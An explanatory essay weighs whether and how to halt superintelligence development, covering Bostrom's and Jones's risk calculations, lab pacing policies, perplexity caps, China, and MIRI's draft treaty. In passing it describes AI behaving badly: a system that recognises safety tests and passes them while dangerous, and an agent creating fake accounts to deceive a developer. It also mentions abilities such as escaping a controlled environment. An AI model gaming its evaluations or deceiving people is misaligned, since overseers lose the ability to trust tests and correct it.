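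About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases of ageing that a superintelligence might learn to cure. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

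This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually a few years. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's basic formula, the best time to launch is after about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and after about eight months if it starts at 20%. In both cases, the chance of killing everyone is still roughly 19% at launch, but waiting longer would lose more life-years to ordinary deaths than it would save through greater safety. So by this method it is best to wait, but to launch long before there is anything close to proof of safety.

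Bostrom prefers to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment so that researchers can study the finished system. One version of his calculation assumes that a system with a 50% chance of causing catastrophe fails half of its safety tests. But a system that recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour could pass all of them. MIRI would add that it may be too late to pause once the system is finished.

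The calculation counts only the interests of people now alive. In a note to the online *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the effect on future generations too, and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. He showed in 2003 that if future generations count equally, even very long delays can be worthwhile. Many living people also care whether humanity continues after them, and measuring only their own life expectancy leaves this out. In a reply on Substack, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

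In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from income instead of lifespan. He supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Another year of AI is then worth the danger until a year of life is worth ten times a person's annual consumption, which is the 10% gain divided by the 1% risk. In the United States, the ratio is about six, since a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by what people will pay to avoid the risk of death. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

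How fast the ratio rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income diminishes. Under log utility, a standard assumption in economics, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. The ratio then rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow about 55-fold for the ratio to go from six to ten. This takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the cumulative risk of extinction over that time is about 33%. With stronger risk aversion (a coefficient of 2, where log utility has 1), each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before. The ratio then reaches ten once consumption has grown by 57%, which takes about four and a half years at the same growth rate, with a cumulative extinction risk of about 4%.

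The two answers differ so much because log utility has no upper limit, so enough wealth can compensate for almost any gamble. Under the stronger assumption, wellbeing has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly near it, so even unlimited wealth could add little to the wellbeing they would be risking.

Jones's second version assumes a single risk, taken at the start, and allows for AI that also extends lives. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

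| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to log utility (1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Stronger (2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Stronger still (3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make a large difference because extra years do not lose value the way extra income does. A person who would gain a century of life can rationally accept a considerable risk of losing the years they have. Hinton's 10% risk estimate would be too high for a risk-averse person who expected only wealth from AI, but acceptable to one who expected the death rate to halve. MIRI's 90% would be too high in all but one case.

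Jones calls the annual risks in the first version "completely made up". If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, stopping immediately would be the right choice, even under log utility. The calculations also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity, and many people would disagree. Jones leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk, and says that a delay may be the best choice. The figures in the table are therefore more useful as possible risk thresholds for ending a halt than as arguments against one.

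In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm backs AI companies, claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He is right that delay has victims, but he counts only the deaths from waiting and not those that unsafe AI could cause. The same reasoning would condemn every clinical trial that delayed a useful drug.

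The number of lives lost because of a halt would depend on what it stopped. Most proposed halts would not restrict existing medical AI, and many new drugs may not need superintelligence. Bostrom expects even near-AGI systems to reduce death rates slowly, because treatments must go through lengthy trials. He also accepts that if effective anti-ageing treatments arrived without AGI, the best launch date could be considerably later.

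### Does a halt distract from present harms?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the 2023 pause letter came from researchers who already criticized AI companies. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a joint statement that March, the four objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the mass use of other people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

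They were right that a halt would do little about these harms, since a company could have observed the pause while continuing every practice they described. But concern about extinction doesn't necessarily crowd out concern about the present. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

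Those experiments measured public concern, but legislators have limited time and might well pass one AI law instead of two. The choice between the two kinds of law is also less stark than it was in 2023. An AI agent that sets up fake accounts to deceive a software developer is causing harm now and is also evidence about whether anyone can control its successors.

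## Why do the frontier labs refuse a halt, and could one be enforced?

The heads of the frontier labs accept much of the case for caution but still refuse to stop. Their main reason is that a lab or country that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

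The fear of authoritarian states is a reason to oppose a halt only if those states would ignore it. The appeal to benefits applies to any halt, though less to a short one. The argument about rivals also works only if the lab that stops is more careful than the one that overtakes it. Every lab can believe it is the more careful one, but they can't all be right. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

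### From conditional pauses to pacing

Three years earlier, Hubinger had defended a different answer to the problem of rivals, a conditional pause. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which committed it to stop training more capable models if they reached a stated danger level before matching safeguards existed. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger argued that a pause needs clear conditions for stopping and resuming, and that labs would accept such conditions more readily before they applied. Governments could later make the commitments compulsory.

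This approach was weak because the commitments were voluntary and would become hard to keep just when they mattered. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its promise to stop regardless of what competitors did. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. Time reported that Anthropic would now consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

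In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes the company as wanting the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and finds it convenient for a company with billions of dollars in revenue to propose that its competitors stop. Scientific American noted that the call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. Commercial motives are a good reason to distrust a promise that nobody can check, but they don't make a verified agreement less useful.

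In July, employees of several labs took up the idea in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 had signed by the day after publication, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

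Security incidents at the labs in the summer and autumn of 2026 made the discussion more urgent. Nolan reports that outside experts told Fortune OpenAI might already have crossed the "critical" threshold at which its own policy required a pause, but the company had not confirmed this. In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

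OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now requires safety cases. It also reviews models before they move from research to staff use and again before release. The pause shows that a lab can stop alone for 11 days, but it is little evidence of whether one could stop for a year. The leading American labs are often a few months apart, so a lab that stopped for that long could fall behind its rivals.

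### The November proposals

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators with roughly the access of employees, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The pacing element would let the government block models that reached certain capability levels before safety had caught up. This is much like the old conditional pause, except that it would bind every company.

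The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The newspaper attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 partly to investor pressure. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month.

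Two analyses suggest that the measures would delay AI progress only slightly. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects for the AI Futures Project, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for automation and Gould and Bostock's for superintelligence.

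| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 60 days because it applies to several generations of models. The delay is still short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

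The two sets of estimates aren't independent, and both are very uncertain. But even if they were too low by half, a 60-day wait would be much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland is less critical of the 14 days, which he considers useful practice for a longer wait.

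In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than for waiting periods. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. If every lab complied, this would amount to a series of halts, each lasting until the labs met a safety condition. However, Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

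The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, with lower values being better. If the model's average error, or loss, is *L*, its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published his company's figures, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. Loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal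 measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had both a lower loss and a lower ability score than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

Kaplan adds that a lab could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a cap would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that models with a fixed perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models. If the same is true of the frontier labs' models, a cap on perplexity could slow progress substantially, by up to half, but could not halt it.

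Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has been more open to a pause in principle. He said in an interview at Davos in January 2026 that he would favour one if every other company and country joined. In October, according to The Free Press Journal, he expected AGI within two to three years, which would leave little time to arrange such an agreement.

### Would China carry on?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the objection in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." How much a pause would hurt the United States depends on how far behind China is. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public American models on 3 December. The American labs also have stronger unreleased models. Amodei estimates, in a passage reprinted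 in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

Catching up is easier than leading, though, because a follower can copy proven methods and train on the leader's outputs. If the American labs stopped, Chinese developers would reach the present frontier fairly quickly, but would then have to advance it with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia.

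Bessent's argument is therefore strong against a long American halt with no agreement. It is weak against a treaty that includes China and fairly weak against a pause of a few months. Anthropic itself says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which gives them some room to slow down. If MIRI is right that nobody can yet control a superintelligence, building one first would not be a victory.

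Beijing has called for international rules on AI without offering to stop developing it. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 urges cooperation on safety but contains no cap on training. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same time. A Chinese safety framework from September 2025 treats loss of control over AI as a risk to prevent. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A policy report from IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the two governments' talks on AI to prepare guidelines and verification methods. Bessent is certain that China would refuse a halt, but the evidence doesn't show whether it would.

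Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American labs resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

### How a treaty would work

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI starts with a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would govern the agreement through an executive council. The researchers estimate that an American pause alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so both countries have to take part. A deal between the two without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

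The coalition would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Several existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, took more than 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system.

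To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few factories can make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need about two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

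Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. At first this would require continuous physical access. Later, secure hardware might do some of the checking. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes chips that report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their permission. But Scher and colleagues warn that such technology is at an early stage, and that the owner of chips nobody had located could refuse to install the necessary updates.

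The treaty would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited work, so governments could monitor compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows.

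Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If the coalition found anyone working towards superintelligence, it would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use "other means" to disrupt the project. That wording leaves room for sabotage or military force. The threat of force might deter a small country, but using force against a nuclear power could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

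*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the British campaign group ControlAI, also combines limits on computing power with international oversight. Its prohibition on superintelligence would last 20 years, whereas MIRI's halt has no fixed end. Unlike MIRI, ControlAI would also ban particular abilities, such as improving other AI systems or escaping from a controlled environment. Such bans address the danger more directly than limits on computing power, but they are harder to apply before training. ControlAI would also set up a joint international laboratory.

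### Better algorithms and surveillance

Limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After a little over four years at that rate, training that now takes 10^24 operations would take only 10^22 and would no longer need approval. Eventually an ordinary computer could be enough. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

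Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said in November that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". He was answering Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, on a panel described in *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). Hendrycks had called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exemptions for narrow models such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. Under his proposal, labs could keep selling access to existing models while making them more secure.

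Hodak's description doesn't fit a limit on the largest training runs, because those need enormous data centres that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. It would fit much better if improved algorithms made dangerous training possible on home computers. To avoid monitoring everyone's computer, MIRI proposes monitoring a small number of researchers. That is still a serious intrusion, and a government could abuse it. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more.

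The more serious problem is that their plan may be out of date. They wrote in 2025 that it would be sufficient if governments adopted it then, and that a halt had to come before anyone trained a system able to automate much of AI research. Otherwise inspectors would also have to control how people used existing models, which would require "more invasive measures". The labs' current models already speed up research considerably, so a treaty signed now would probably have to restrict their use as well as new training. Its drafters could also no longer assume that only a few thousand specialists were able to make progress.

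### Could a pause make the next jump larger?

In the EA Forum's 2023 debate on pausing AI, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire. While large training runs were illegal, safety researchers would have only older models to work with, and less careful countries might take the lead. Chips would also keep improving, so when the pause ended, labs could use all the added computing power at once, and AI abilities might jump faster than anyone could study them.

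The size of the jump depends on which kinds of progress continue during the pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same budget would buy 32 times as much after a ten-year pause. If algorithms also kept improving threefold each year, they would multiply the effect of that computing power by about 59,000. The second figure is surely too high, because researchers need large experiments to find and test many improvements. Even so, Belrose's objection applies much more strongly to a pause on training alone than to MIRI's treaty, which would also stop most of the research.

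Regulators could reduce the jump further by raising the computing limit in small steps and studying the models trained at each one. But a country that openly broke the treaty would not follow those steps, and under MIRI's plan it would still have its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a country might build superintelligence before others could intervene. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but it would mean losing the existing AI services the treaty is designed to preserve.
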